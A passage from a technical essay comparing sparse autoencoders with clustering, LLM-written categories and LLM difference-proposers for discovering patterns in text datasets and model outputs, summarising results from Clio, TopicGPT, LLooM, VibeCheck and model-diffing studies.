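Peng, Movva and colleagues have since softened their position on known concepts. In 2025, their title recommended using SAEs to discover unknown concepts and "not to act on known concepts". The 2026 version, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, drops the second half. The 2025 abstract said the distinction "cleanly separates" the negative results from the positive ones, and the 2026 abstract omits "cleanly". The new abstract also replaces "while" with "even if" when it says SAEs may be less effective on known concepts, which leaves more room for SAEs to do well there. The claim about discovery became stronger, changing from "powerful tools" to "especially powerful tools". This makes the comparison with clustering and language models more important, because a tool can be useful for discovery without being especially good at it.

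One opposing view discussed in the revised paper is that the most important problems involve known concepts. This is plausible for much safety work, since a company that wants to block requests for help with weapons knows what it is looking for. But an auditor often knows only part of what matters. For example, studies of language models in hiring have tested whether a candidate's race or gender affects the decision. Peng and colleagues suggest using SAEs to look for other properties of an application that affect the decision and that people may not have thought to test.

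The other view is that the division between known and unknown concepts is too sharp. HypotheSAEs gives this view some support. The SAE finds candidate concepts, but once a candidate has a label it is a known concept, and from then on a language model reads the headlines without using the feature.

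## The case for simpler exploratory tools: clustering and categories written by language models

If the language model that labels and checks the candidates in HypotheSAEs could also propose them, the SAE would be unnecessary. This approach needs no activations, so an analyst can use any model available through an API, including the strongest closed ones. A token-level SAE works only with an open reader model that already has a trained dictionary. The analyst can also put a better language model into the same pipeline as soon as it comes out, whereas a new reader model needs a newly trained dictionary.

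The analyst can also decide what should count as a category. *Beyond One Output* (2026), a study of how people compare language model outputs, found that its participants had no agreed way to measure how much texts vary. One participant wondered whether a model's stories about a boy and his pet are similar if the plots differ but the boy is always named Joe and the dog Fido. The answer depends on what the analyst wants to know. A language model can take that into account, but an SAE's features are already fixed when the analyst chooses a question.

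### Grouping documents by subject

The classical tool for exploring a collection of texts is the topic model, and the best-known one is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), from 2003. LDA assumes that each document has a mixture of topics, say 70% baseball and 30% money, and that each word is produced by drawing a topic from the mixture and then a word from that topic's list of probabilities. Fitting the model means finding the topics and mixtures that would make the real documents most likely. LDA ignores word order, and each topic is a list of words that a person has to interpret. *TopicGPT* (Pham, Hoyle and colleagues, 2023) shows an article about a classical music festival in a Chicago park that LDA assigned to a topic with the top words "city, building, area, new, park".

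Grootendorst (2022), in *BERTopic*, starts from dense embeddings instead. His program embeds each document and compresses the embeddings to fewer dimensions, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions the nearest neighbour is hardly closer than the farthest. A clustering algorithm then looks for dense regions and makes each one a topic. It leaves the documents between them ungrouped. To name a topic, the program scores each word *t* in cluster *c*:

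W(t, c) = tf(t, c) × log(1 + A / tf(t))

Here tf(t, c) is the number of times the word occurs in the cluster, tf(t) is its count across all clusters, and A is the average number of words per cluster. Suppose A is 10,000. If "the" occurs 600 times in a cluster and 50,000 times overall, it scores 109. If "goalkeeper" occurs 80 times in the cluster and 100 times overall, it scores 369, so it becomes part of the topic's name and "the" does not.

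Grootendorst measured coherence, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher when a topic's top words tend to occur together. On a collection of newsgroup posts, BERTopic scored 0.166 and LDA scored 0.058. But a coherent list of words may not be a useful category. Pham and colleagues compared each method's groups with categories that people had given to Wikipedia articles, and LDA matched them better than BERTopic did, scoring 0.64 against 0.58 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Grootendorst also expected BERTopic to improve with each new embedding model, but his comparison of four models provides little evidence for this. The oldest model did best on the newsgroup posts, though it did badly on Donald Trump's tweets.

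The main weakness of clustering for exploration is that embeddings mostly reflect a text's topic. In *Concept Induction*, Lam, Teoh and colleagues (2024) ran BERTopic on misogynistic social media posts and got topics such as "women, power, female", which don't show how the posts describe women in power. BERTopic also puts each document in one group at most. A sarcastic reply about taxes will probably be grouped with sincere ones, and no group will show the analyst that some replies are sarcastic.

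### Clustering the answer to a question

Both problems become smaller if one clusters a description of each document instead of the document itself. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic uses to study conversations with its Claude models. It has five steps:

1. A language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done. The answer is called a facet.
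2. The system embeds the answers and clusters them.
3. A language model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and a summary.
4. Further rounds of clustering and prompting arrange the clusters in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad groups down to thousands of narrow ones.
5. An analyst browses the result on a map and can colour it by another facet, such as the language or the share of refusals.

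The question in the first step determines which conversations count as similar. If it is about the task, a request for a poem about tax law is grouped with a request for a poem about bees. Embeddings of the full conversations might well group the tax poem with other texts on tax. The hierarchy is useful too, because an SAE's dictionary is a long unordered list. Several SAE designs are meant to arrange features in a hierarchy, but *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) tested some of them on images and found that good hierarchies are still hard to get.

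To evaluate Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations from a known set of categories. Clio recovered the right category for 94% of them, compared with 5% for guessing. This task is easier than finding an unexpected pattern in real data, because the categories were topics and a model had written the conversations to fit them.

I find the practical results more convincing. Clio showed a large cluster of conversations from many accounts, all asking for search-engine keywords on the same subject. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but an investigation found that the accounts were working together. The team also compared how often the safety classifiers flagged each cluster's conversations with how worrying a language model rated them. This showed that the classifiers were flagging the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters and missing many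 translations of sexually explicit text. These are discoveries in Peng and colleagues' sense, since the analysis produced the concepts.

Tamkin and colleagues concede that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, because a pattern has to recur in many conversations to form a cluster. Clio can also miss a common pattern if the facet leaves it out. For example, if the facet is the user's task, a conversation in which the model puts a goblin into its tax advice is still summarised as "help with a tax return". An analyst could ask about metaphors instead, but would first have to suspect that something was wrong with them. By contrast, an ordinary clustering tool might have found the fan fiction in the Dolci data about the pond, because those stories share a plot.

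### Proposing differences and checking them

If the analyst has two sets of texts, a language model can read some of each and suggest how they differ. Many of its suggestions will be wrong, so a second step tests them on more data. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, built an early system of this kind around GPT-3. They showed it five texts from each set and had it complete a sentence about how one set differed from the other. They repeated this with different texts until they had 60 candidates. For each candidate, another model judged which text had more of the proposed property in 400 random pairs, with one text from each set. The system returned the five candidates for which these judgments most reliably identified which text came from which set.

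The test used 54 datasets for which people had already described the difference between the two classes. For 76% of the datasets, at least one of the best system's five answers was close to a human description. A smaller version of GPT-3 with no checking step reached 7%. The check alone raised this figure to 31%, and training the model on examples of the task raised it to 61%.

The system also found a problem with SUBJ, a dataset that several recent papers in the researchers' own field had used to test whether models can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. It described the subjective sentences as film reviews and the objective ones as plot summaries, which is how the dataset's creators had put it together. A model could therefore do well on SUBJ by recognising plot summaries. This finding is similar to the one about full stops in the ChatGPT data, and it required neither an SAE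 nor a probe.

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, added a statement of what the analyst wants to know. For a proposed property *h* and two sets of texts A and B, their system estimates

V(h) = E_A[T(h, x)] − E_B[T(h, x)]

where T(h, x) is how certain a judge is, from 0 to 1, that *h* is true of text *x*. V is therefore roughly the difference between the shares of texts that have the property. Reviews of a low-cost branch of Air Canada, for example, mentioned a lack of legroom more often than reviews of the main airline, with a V of 0.16. On a sample of real problems, 79% of the proposals were relevant to the analyst's goal when the model had been told the goal, and 52% when it had not.

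The same paper includes a harder test with 300 artificial problems, in which the two sets of texts differed in a relevant way and in a more obvious but irrelevant way. For instance, one set might be English texts about sport and the other French texts about art, while the goal mentioned only the topic. With the goal and the checking step, an older OpenAI model's top answer was right 12% of the time. Switching to GPT-4, with no other change to the method, raised this to 27%. That is still low for a difference present in at least 60% of the texts.

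*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) adapted the approach to comparing two language models. They define a vibe as a scale on which two replies to the same prompt can differ, for example from formal to friendly. GPT-4o reads replies in small batches and proposes scales, and two other models judge which reply is higher on each one. The system drops any scale on which the judges hardly agree or the two models being compared hardly differ. It then fits a logistic regression that uses the remaining scales to predict which model wrote which reply. GPT-4o reads the pairs that the regression got wrong and looks for differences not yet on the list.

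This last step made a large difference in the comparison of Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. After one round, the scales identified the author of a reply 69% of the time, compared with 72% for a ready-made list of ten common differences between models. After three rounds, the scales reached 80%. But the ready-made list predicted which reply users would prefer about as well as the discovered scales did, at around 61%. By this measure, an analyst who wanted to understand users' preferences would have gained little by exploring.

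A proposer can also miss differences that people notice. When comparing ChatGPT's answers with people's answers, VibeCheck found most of the differences that 200 human annotators had noticed, but missed that ChatGPT sometimes made up facts. Dunlap and colleagues think it missed this because GPT-4o has similar weaknesses. They also warn that a second run can give different results.

The more basic problem is that the proposer reads only a sample. If 1% of a model's replies have some odd property, a random sample of 60 has a 45% chance of containing at least one such reply and a 12% chance of containing two or more, which is probably the minimum needed to notice a pattern. The checking step may cover thousands of texts, but it can only test what the proposer has suggested. Current models can read far more than five texts at once, which helps but may not solve the problem. Jiang and colleagues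 found that a model reading a thousand texts at a time detected planted patterns in some orderings of the data and missed them in others.

### Categories written by a language model

A language model can also write a full set of categories for a single dataset. In TopicGPT, GPT-4 reads about a thousand sampled documents one at a time, along with the list of topics so far. For each document, it either picks a topic from the list or adds a new one with a one-sentence description. The system then merges near-duplicate topics and deletes rare ones. A cheaper model assigns the remaining documents to topics and quotes a passage to support each decision, so a person can check it.

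TopicGPT scored 0.74 on the Wikipedia articles, compared with 0.64 for LDA and 0.58 for BERTopic. Its lead over LDA was smaller on summaries of bills from the US Congress, at 0.57 to 0.52. The categories therefore resemble those a person would write, but the scores don't measure whether TopicGPT can find something a person would overlook. A method good at that might even score worse.

The list of topics also depends on choices that ought not to matter much. Pham and colleagues ran TopicGPT on the bills in several ways:

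| What they changed | Number of topics | Match with human categories |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79 | 0.57 |
| A different sample of documents | 73 | 0.57 |
| The same sample in a different order | 118 | 0.55 |
| Three more example topics in the prompt | 123 | 0.50 |
| A prompt written for the Wikipedia articles | 147 | 0.55 |

The match with human categories stays fairly stable while the number of topics doubles. This is acceptable for an overview of the data, but a problem for an analyst who wants to know whether a particular narrow topic exists. Deleting rare topics adds to the problem. In the bills, it removed "Culture", a topic people had assigned to 23 of 32,661 documents.

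Lam and colleagues built LLooM to find more specific concepts. A language model first reduces each document to a few short bullet points. LLooM clusters the bullet points from all documents together, so different parts of one document can end up in different clusters. A stronger model then looks for patterns within each cluster. For each pattern, it writes a name and a test, such as whether the text dismisses women's concerns. Another model applies every test to every document. Documents that fit no concept, or only very broad ones, go through the process again. The analyst can direct the search with a seed such as "social issues".

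In four analyses, LLooM's concepts covered an average of 93% of the documents, compared with 77.7% for BERTopic, and LLooM produced twice as many topics that its developers rated as high quality. Vague categories can easily raise coverage, so the quality rating is more informative, though the developers were judging their own system. Lam and colleagues also gave LLooM to researchers who had already studied two of the datasets. In a collection of political posts, it suggested a concept they had not noticed, attacks on the other party's positions.

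I think one advantage of LLooM's concepts over SAE features deserves more attention. An SAE feature's label can describe the feature poorly, as in *AxBench*. LLooM avoids this problem because a written test defines each category. The judge may apply the test badly, but a person can read the same test and check the judge's decisions.

More recent tools give the language model more control over the analysis. *GPTopic* (2024) lets a user chat about a set of topics while a model decides whether to search them, split one or merge several. Agents like those of Sengupta and colleagues go further. They can make up for some of the limits of sampling by counting a candidate pattern in the whole dataset, but they still have to find that pattern in a summary and some sample texts.

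### Are SAEs topic models?

So far the SAE and the topic model have looked like rivals. Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, argue that an SAE on dense embeddings is a topic model already. They adapt LDA's imaginary writer to produce an embedding instead of words. The embedding *x* is a sum of many small contributions, each of which comes from one topic and points in that topic's direction. If θ is the document's mixture of topics and *s* is the total strength of the contributions, then

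x = W a + noise, where a = sθ

and each column of W is the direction of one topic. The next step is to find the most probable *a* for a given *x*. If the noise is normally distributed with variance σ², a poor reconstruction is penalised by its squared error. If large values of *s* are exponentially less likely, at a rate β, there is also a penalty of βs. The entries of θ are non-negative and add up to one, so *s* is simply the sum of the entries of *a*, or ‖a‖₁. The most probable *a* is therefore the one that minimises

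‖x − Wa‖² / 2σ² + β‖a‖₁

Multiplying this by 2σ² gives the SAE loss given at the beginning, with λ = 2σ²β. Each feature is a topic, and its activation shows how much of that topic the document contains.

The result depends on assumptions about how embeddings arise. One is that topics vary independently, which is unlikely for related topics such as dogs and pets. The derivation shows that the SAE loss would be the right one for data that fit these assumptions, but it does not show how closely real embeddings fit them. It still offers an explanation for the results so far. If features are themes that combine to describe a text, there is less reason to expect any single feature to be a precise detector or to work well for steering.

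Girrbach and Akata also tested SAEs as topic models on five collections of texts. They gave each of 3,072 features a list of typical words and merged similar features into 50 to 500 topics. They then gave a language model five words from one topic and an intruder from another. Guessing would identify the intruder 17% of the time. With 50 topics, the model identified it 54% of the time for the SAE and 45% for the best of eight other topic models. With 500 topics, the figures were 40% and 32%.

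They left out BERTopic because it gives each document at most one topic and so isn't directly comparable, and they didn't test TopicGPT or LLooM. The comparison therefore lacks the alternatives that matter most for an analyst today. The merging step also applied ordinary clustering to features instead of documents, so even the SAE's topics came partly from a simpler tool.

The argument applies less well to token-level SAEs. Girrbach and Akata derived it for embeddings of whole documents, which mainly capture themes but also carry some information about sentiment, length and style. Goodfire's dictionary has a feature for the word "the" before an abstract noun. This feature is hard to call a topic, and an analyst would be unlikely to request it as a facet in Clio.

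## Finding differences and correlations: sparse features against a language model

Jiang and colleagues compared an SAE with a language model on two exploratory tasks. The first, dataset diffing, is finding properties that are more frequent in one set of texts than in another. The second is finding correlations between properties, meaning that they occur in the same texts more often than chance would predict. The SAE method used Llama 3.3 70B as its reader model, with Goodfire's dictionary of 65,536 features. The main baseline was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap Google model from 2025, which also wrote labels for the SAE method and judged most of the results.

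### How each method looks for differences

A feature's frequency in a dataset is the share of documents in which it is active on at least one token. To compare datasets A and B, the researchers subtract one frequency from the other for every feature *i*:

d_i = f_i(A) − f_i(B)

To find what is special about one model among many, they subtract the highest frequency among the others:

d_i = f_i(target) − max f_i(others)

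Suppose 60% of the target model's replies include a clarifying question, compared with 15% for one other model and almost none for the rest. The difference between the target's rate and the highest rate among the other models is 45 percentage points. If even one other model's rate matched the target's, the difference would be zero.

The researchers keep up to 200 features with the largest differences. Gemini writes a new label for each one and then condenses the overlapping labels into at most ten hypotheses. So the SAE method also depends on a language model, but only to describe differences already found by arithmetic.

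In the rival method, adapted from VibeCheck, Gemini finds the differences itself by reading the replies to one prompt at a time and listing how they differ. When the target is compared with nine other models, Gemini is given all nine of their replies at once and looks for properties that only the target's reply has. The researchers turned these observations into hypotheses in two ways. In one, Gemini summarised them in batches and then summarised the summaries. In the other, an algorithm grouped them into ten clusters by their dense embeddings, and Gemini named each cluster.

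An LLM judge, again Gemini, then checked every reply for each proposed property. Jiang and colleagues counted a hypothesis as valid if the property's frequency differed by more than one percentage point. This is a low bar, because with 1,000 replies from each model, a gap of one or two points could easily be chance, and the judge tested the hypotheses on the same replies that had suggested them.

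Reply length can also distort the SAE's results. A feature counts as present if it is active on even one token, so a model that writes longer replies will have higher frequencies for many features. The judge only partly corrects this, because a longer reply also has more room for the property itself.

### When the answer is known

The researchers first tested the SAE on known differences. They compared descriptions of films from a single genre with descriptions of other films, and ordinary chat replies with replies in a particular tone, such as sarcastic or casual. GPT-5 scored how closely each answer matched the name of the genre or tone, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 otherwise.

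| Test | SAE | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Tones | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The two columns measure different things. The SAE's answer was the labels of its top five features, and GPT-5 was instructed to score the closest match when an answer had several items. The language model gave only one sentence about the top difference, which favours the SAE because it effectively had five attempts. On the other hand, the language model was GPT-5 itself, which is stronger than Gemini 2.5 Flash and was grading its own answers. The SAE's labels were Goodfire's originals, without the relabelling and summarising in the full method. The scores show that both approaches can find an obvious difference, but not which is better at it.

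One of the SAE's lower scores looks undeserved. For the "organized" tone, its top feature was labeled as transitions between questions and answers in educational content, and this label scored 0.5. But the instruction for that tone was to structure replies as a list of frequently asked questions, so the label described the model's behavior more precisely than the official answer did.

### When nobody knows the answer

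The more informative tests used real models. Jiang and colleagues compared each of Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro with nine other leading models of 2025, using 1,000 chat prompts. They also compared LLaVA-Next, a model that handles images, with Vicuna-7B, the text model it was built from. They then gave 2,000 coding problems to Gemini 2.5 Flash, with and without a note saying that it was being evaluated or that it was deployed in production.

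The next table is calculated from the valid hypotheses listed for each method. Each cell gives the number of valid hypotheses, then their average and largest differences in percentage points.

| Comparison | SAE | Gemini, summarising | Gemini, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 and nine others | 4; 33; 46 | 3; 11; 18 | 5; 15; 46 |
| GPT-OSS-120B and nine others | 4; 22; 38 | 5; 7; 17 | 5; 17; 35 |
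| Gemini 2.5 Pro and nine others | 2; 26; 51 | 1; 8; 8 | 1; 13; 13 |
| LLaVA-Next and Vicuna | 4; 6; 16 | 6; 4; 7 | 4; 3; 5 |
| Deployment note and no note | 5; 16; 18 | 8; 12; 16 | 10; 10; 18 |
| Evaluation note and no note | 6; 19; 23 | 9; 9; 17 | 9; 14; 20 |

The SAE has the highest average in every row, which is the result Jiang and colleagues emphasise. But averages favour methods that list only a few large differences. In the comparison with the deployment note, Gemini's clustering method found a top difference about as large as the SAE's. Its average was lower because it also found several small but valid differences, which would leave an analyst no worse off.

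The largest differences are a better guide, and they give mixed results. For Grok-4, the SAE's top hypothesis was that it offers further help, often at the end of a reply. Gemini's clustering method produced almost the same hypothesis, with a similar difference. Both methods also found that GPT-OSS-120B tends to use tables. The SAE did much better on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it identified openings such as "Of course!", with a difference of 51 points. The clustering method described these as engaging or appreciative opening remarks, and the difference was only 13 points. The wording of a hypothesis can therefore matter as much as noticing the pattern.

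The SAE also found garbled characters in GPT-OSS-120B's replies, at a rate 35 percentage points higher than in the model with the next-highest rate. Neither language model method listed this difference. The garbling may come from how the replies were stored rather than from the model, but an analyst would want to know about it either way.

Two further measures are verification rate and coverage. Verification rate is the share of proposed hypotheses that are valid. Coverage is the share of replies in which at least one hypothesis is true of the target model's reply and of no other model's. The SAE helped most in comparisons of one model with nine others, where it scored higher than Gemini on both measures. With only two datasets, its verification rates were similar to Gemini's, and its coverage was similar or slightly worse.

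Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is because Gemini describes each difference in its own words, and a difference can be lost when those descriptions are summarised or clustered to measure how common it is. An SAE feature keeps the same identity in every document, so its occurrences can be counted directly. The SAE's advantage should grow with the number of models compared, because Gemini has to find a description that fits the target model and none of the others. The SAE is also cheaper in these cases, since it can reuse the features of each reply in every comparison.

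### A stronger language model method

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, repeated the comparison of the two methods on pairs of models. Neel Nanda is an author of both this paper and the one by Jiang and colleagues. The researchers clustered Gemini's observations with an algorithm that can leave outliers ungrouped, and they discarded clusters that did not point clearly to one model. They also improved the SAE method by giving the reader model the prompt along with the reply, because the meaning of a reply like "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the question was about helping a friend or hurting one.

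They also tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts and replaced the single frequency difference with two measures. A hypothesis has a frequency *f*, the share of reply pairs in which the judge finds the behaviour more in one reply than in the other. Its accuracy *a* is the share of those pairs in which the behaviour belongs to the model that the hypothesis names. The difference score combines the two:

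difference = f × (2a − 1)

A behaviour that occurs in 10% of pairs and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, the same as one that occurs in every pair and identifies the right model 55% of the time. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a rare but reliable sign of a particular model from a common one that is barely better than chance.

In one experiment, Kempf and colleagues compared a Qwen model with a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which makes a model give harmful advice more generally. Both Gemini and the SAE found the problem. Gemini's hypothesis, that the fine-tuned model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice, was 100% accurate with a frequency of 3.4%. The SAE's hypothesis, that it gives counter-intuitive or potentially harmful advice that often sounds overconfident, was 96.5% accurate with a frequency of 17.2%. The SAE scores higher by the formula, 16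 points to 3, but someone checking the model for safety would probably learn more from Gemini's plainer sentence.

Only Gemini's method found that the fine-tuned model's replies were far shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496. The difference is obvious to anyone who reads a few pairs of replies, but because length is a property of the whole reply, a token-level feature can't represent it directly.

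Another experiment compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both methods found that the newer version used more tables, and a direct count confirmed that the share of replies with a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. The Gemini method described tables that organise information, while the SAE method described the pipe and hyphen characters that draw them. The SAE method's hypotheses were more accurate on average here, at 72% compared with 63%. They also explicitly mentioned an increase in mathematical notation, which the Gemini method's hypotheses captured only indirectly.

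Both methods failed in the third experiment, on a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that its user is a woman, likely because the texts contained little evidence of this assumption. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts gave the model much chance to express it, and even on those it rarely did.

Across the three experiments, the methods were about equal in accuracy, frequency and how interesting the hypotheses were, as rated by three other language models. Gemini's hypotheses were more abstract, and the judge usually accepted more of them. There is therefore little reason to start with an SAE when comparing two models, unless small details of wording or format matter. Kempf and colleagues did not compare one model with many, where the SAE's lead had been largest, so that result still stands.

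*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies both SAEs and a language model to transcripts of models in training, on the grounds that the language model's summaries can reveal changes of strategy that are hard to detect from activations. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) refines the approach without SAEs. A language model typically reads 20 pairs of replies from one kind of prompt and proposes a difference, which another language model then tests on held-out replies. Grouping the replies by kind of prompt makes it easier to notice a difference confined to one kind.

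Both studies that directly compared the two methods used Gemini 2.5 Flash to propose the language model's hypotheses. Nobody appears to have published a rerun with a 2026 model, so the results only compare the SAE method with a cheap model from 2025. A newer model would also improve the SAE method by writing better labels, but it would probably improve the language model method more, because there the model has to notice the differences as well as describe them.

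### Measuring which properties occur together

A search for correlations doesn't need a second dataset. The question is whether two properties appear in the same documents more often than they would if they were unrelated. Jiang and colleagues measure this with normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(i, j) = log[ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ] / −log P(i, j)

Here P(i) is the share of documents in which feature *i* is active, and P(i, j) is the share in which features *i* and *j* are both active. If the features are independent, P(i, j) equals P(i) P(j), so the logarithm and the NPMI are both zero. If the features only occur together, the NPMI is 1.

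Suppose that 10 of 1,000 documents are in Croatian, 20 contain many emojis, and all 10 Croatian documents are among those 20. Then P(i, j) is 0.01 and P(i) P(j) is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, so the features occur together 50 times as often as they would by chance. With base-10 logarithms, the NPMI is 1.70 / 2 = 0.85. If 100 documents instead of 20 contained many emojis, the ratio would be 10 and the NPMI 0.5, even though every Croatian document would still contain many emojis.

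A dictionary of 65,536 features has about 2.1 billion pairs, and most strong correlations are uninteresting. For example, texts that mention dogs tend to mention pets. The researchers therefore look for pairs with a high NPMI whose labels have dissimilar meanings, as measured by dense embeddings. They also remove features whose labels describe only grammar or formatting. A person then has to read the remaining pairs and the texts in which they occur.

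Many of those pairs are false leads. Nick and Lily mention a feature labelled as being about black holes that was active on just the word "black". In comments about race, it would look like a surprising link with astronomy. They also found 537 features with the same label, "Offensive request from the user", so one real pattern can fill much of the list.

### Planted correlations

To test the method, Jiang and colleagues hid ten artificial texts among 990 from the Pile, a large and varied collection of text for training language models. In one version, the ten texts were in Croatian and full of emojis. In another, they explained the rules of baseball in slang. In a third, they argued for conservative economic views in an academic tone, which correlated economics with both academic style and conservatism.

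The SAE method recovered all of these. Gemini read the whole collection and could name up to ten correlations. Its success varied with the order of the texts across ten shuffles, even with its settings chosen to minimise randomness.

They then planted the texts in a corpus of 10,000, which Gemini read in ten batches of 1,000. The table gives the number of batches in which Gemini found each correlation.

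| Planted correlation | 0.2% of texts | 0.5% of texts | 1% of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics and academic style | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Economics and conservatism | 1 | 3 | 6 |

A single batch is unreliable. But an analyst who collected the answers from all ten batches would have found all four correlations when the planted texts made up 0.5% of the corpus, though they would have had to read up to 100 proposals. At 0.2%, Gemini missed three of the four. At 0.1%, or ten texts in 10,000, the SAE method still had relevant pairs in its list.

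However, the two methods were not tested in quite the same way. Gemini had to name the correlation among its ten proposals for a batch, while the SAE succeeded if a relevant pair appeared anywhere in its list. The researchers identified relevant pairs by searching the labels for words such as "Croatian" and "emoji", but an analyst who didn't know the answer would have had to recognise it among the other candidates. The SAE also needs suitable features, and an SAE with 16,000 features on a smaller reader model recovered nothing.

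The SAE should still be better at this task. Two features that occur together in only ten of 10,000 texts can have a very high NPMI if they are rare elsewhere. To find the same correlation, Gemini has to link the current text to an earlier one that shares two unrelated properties, without being told which properties to look for.

### Correlations in real collections

The researchers next searched 5,000 internet comments from CivilComments, a dataset for studying toxic language, and 5,000 texts from the Pile. For each pair of features, they had a language model judge check a sample of 1,000 texts for the two properties, then recalculated the NPMI from its answers. Pairs from the SAE generally had higher verified values than correlations proposed by Gemini or by a topic model designed to find related topics. Randomly chosen pairs of features had low verified values, so a high NPMI between features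 is informative about the texts.

The comparison with Gemini is less fair. The SAE method selected its pairs for high NPMI and was then scored on NPMI, while Gemini's proposals were not filtered this way. A better baseline would have Gemini propose many correlations, then measure the NPMI of each and keep the strongest.

A high NPMI also doesn't make a correlation worth knowing. One of Gemini's best results on the Pile, with a verified NPMI of 0.94, was that medical studies use specialised medical terms. At the other extreme, Gemini proposed that comments about media bias also discuss Russian interference in elections, but the judge found no comment in the sample that did both.

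The SAE's results were more useful, though not very surprising. In CivilComments, features for offensive language occurred together with features for race, gender and religion. In the Pile, question-and-answer features occurred with software features, and biographical features with features for lists of categories. The texts behind the Pile pairs came from Stack Exchange and Wikipedia, both known major sources of the dataset. An analyst who didn't know the Pile's sources could have learned something about them from these results.

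### A phrase in Tulu 3's training data

The most convincing case is the search for accidental patterns in 10,000 of Tulu 3's fine-tuning examples. The researchers found that features for mathematics, lists and mathematical formatting in the prompt correlated with features for "hope" in the reply. This seemed odd, so they read the examples and found that replies to many mathematics problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct."

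Gemini missed this. For the same data, it mostly described what the examples were for, such as requests for a Python function that received a Python function in reply. These correlations are true, but anyone who saw a few examples could have guessed them.

Jiang and colleagues then used differences between groups of examples to identify five properties of the prompt that might trigger the sentence. To test them, they had a language model write new problems that varied in these properties, for example in whether they had one part or several numbered parts, and whether they told a story about a character or just posed the problem. They gave the new problems to Tulu 3 and to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the same base model but was not trained on the Tulu data.

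Tulu 3 had learned to use the phrase, but Llama never used it. Problems with several parts and a character triggered it most clearly. Such problems sometimes triggered it even when they were about coding, so the model had connected the phrase with the form of the question as well as with mathematics. The researchers used the data to predict what a model would do on new prompts and then checked the prediction, which goes well beyond finding a repeated phrase.

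Tulu's developers knew the sentence came from a formatting instruction they had given to the model that wrote the examples. It is unclear whether they wanted Tulu 3 to repeat the sentence.

A much simpler method might also have found it. The replies contain the same five words in the same order, so a program could count every five-word sequence and list the most common ones. Unlike a search for "goblin", this doesn't require guessing which words to look for. A second count could show which words in the prompts tend to occur with the phrase. Jiang and colleagues report no such baseline, so their result shows that the SAE found something Gemini missed, but doesn't show that an SAE was necessary.

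Phrase counts would have helped less with the next step, because "a problem with a character in it" is not a fixed string like "I hope it is correct". Nor is a habit that a model words differently each time. The ideal test case for an SAE would be an unexpected pattern with no fixed wording, and in the Tulu case only the prompts have one.

### Changes across OpenAI's models

The same tools can track trends across a series of models. Jiang and colleagues collected replies to 1,000 chat prompts from five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, and kept the features whose frequency rose with every new model. If frequencies varied at random, one feature in 120 would pass this filter, or about 550 in the whole dictionary. They therefore sorted the features by the difference in frequency between the oldest and newest models, relabelled the top 50 and had a judge check the resulting hypotheses.

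Replies became more nuanced with each generation of models, mentioning trade-offs and objections more often. From GPT-4.1 onwards, the models also ended replies with personalised offers to explore some detail further.

Correlations between prompts and replies revealed a change that appears only in certain situations. About 70 pairs of features had become more strongly linked over the model generations. The researchers chose, largely out of interest, a pair that linked role-play in the prompt with poetic descriptions of nature in the reply. A closer look showed that the second feature was about describing objects and settings as if they were alive. They wrote 185 new role-play prompts with GPT-4o's help and found that later models did this more often, with GPT-5 doing it almost every time. An evaluator would have had little reason to test GPT-5 for this.

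## Grouping and retrieving documents: sparse features against dense embeddings

Analysts who want to group or search documents usually start with dense embeddings, which capture what a text is about better than how it is written. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) measured the difference on 62,899 documents that language models wrote to specification, with unusual combinations such as professional sermons about biotechnology. Classifiers trained on dense embeddings scored up to 0.89 out of 1 at recognising a document's subject, but only 0.26 at recognising its genre, partly because there were 133 genres and only 21 subjects. But embedding similarity was also hardly better than chance at showing whether two documents shared a register or an intended audience. The embedding models were fairly small, so larger ones may do better.

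An analyst can discard the subject-matter features from an SAE embedding. Jiang and colleagues use this for targeted clustering, which groups documents by a property the analyst chooses, such as tone or style of reasoning.

### Clustering along a chosen axis

The method has five steps:

1. The analyst describes the axis in a phrase or two, such as "step by step reasoning". A language model can suggest more phrases.
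2. A program keeps the few hundred features whose labels are closest in meaning to the phrases.
3. It binarises the remaining features, so that each document becomes a set of properties.
4. It computes the Jaccard similarity of every pair of documents.
5. It groups the documents by spectral clustering.

The Jaccard similarity of two sets is the number of properties they share, divided by the number that at least one of them has:

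J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

In the earlier example with four features, "The dog slept" had the features "dogs" and "sleep", while "I love dogs" had "dogs", "affection" and "first-person speaker". They share one feature out of four, so their similarity is 0.25. If the analyst keeps only the two features about subject matter, "dogs" and "sleep", the similarity rises to 0.5. With only "affection" and "first-person speaker", it falls to 0. The measure ignores features that both documents lack, because two documents lack nearly all of a large dictionary's features and would otherwise always look alike.

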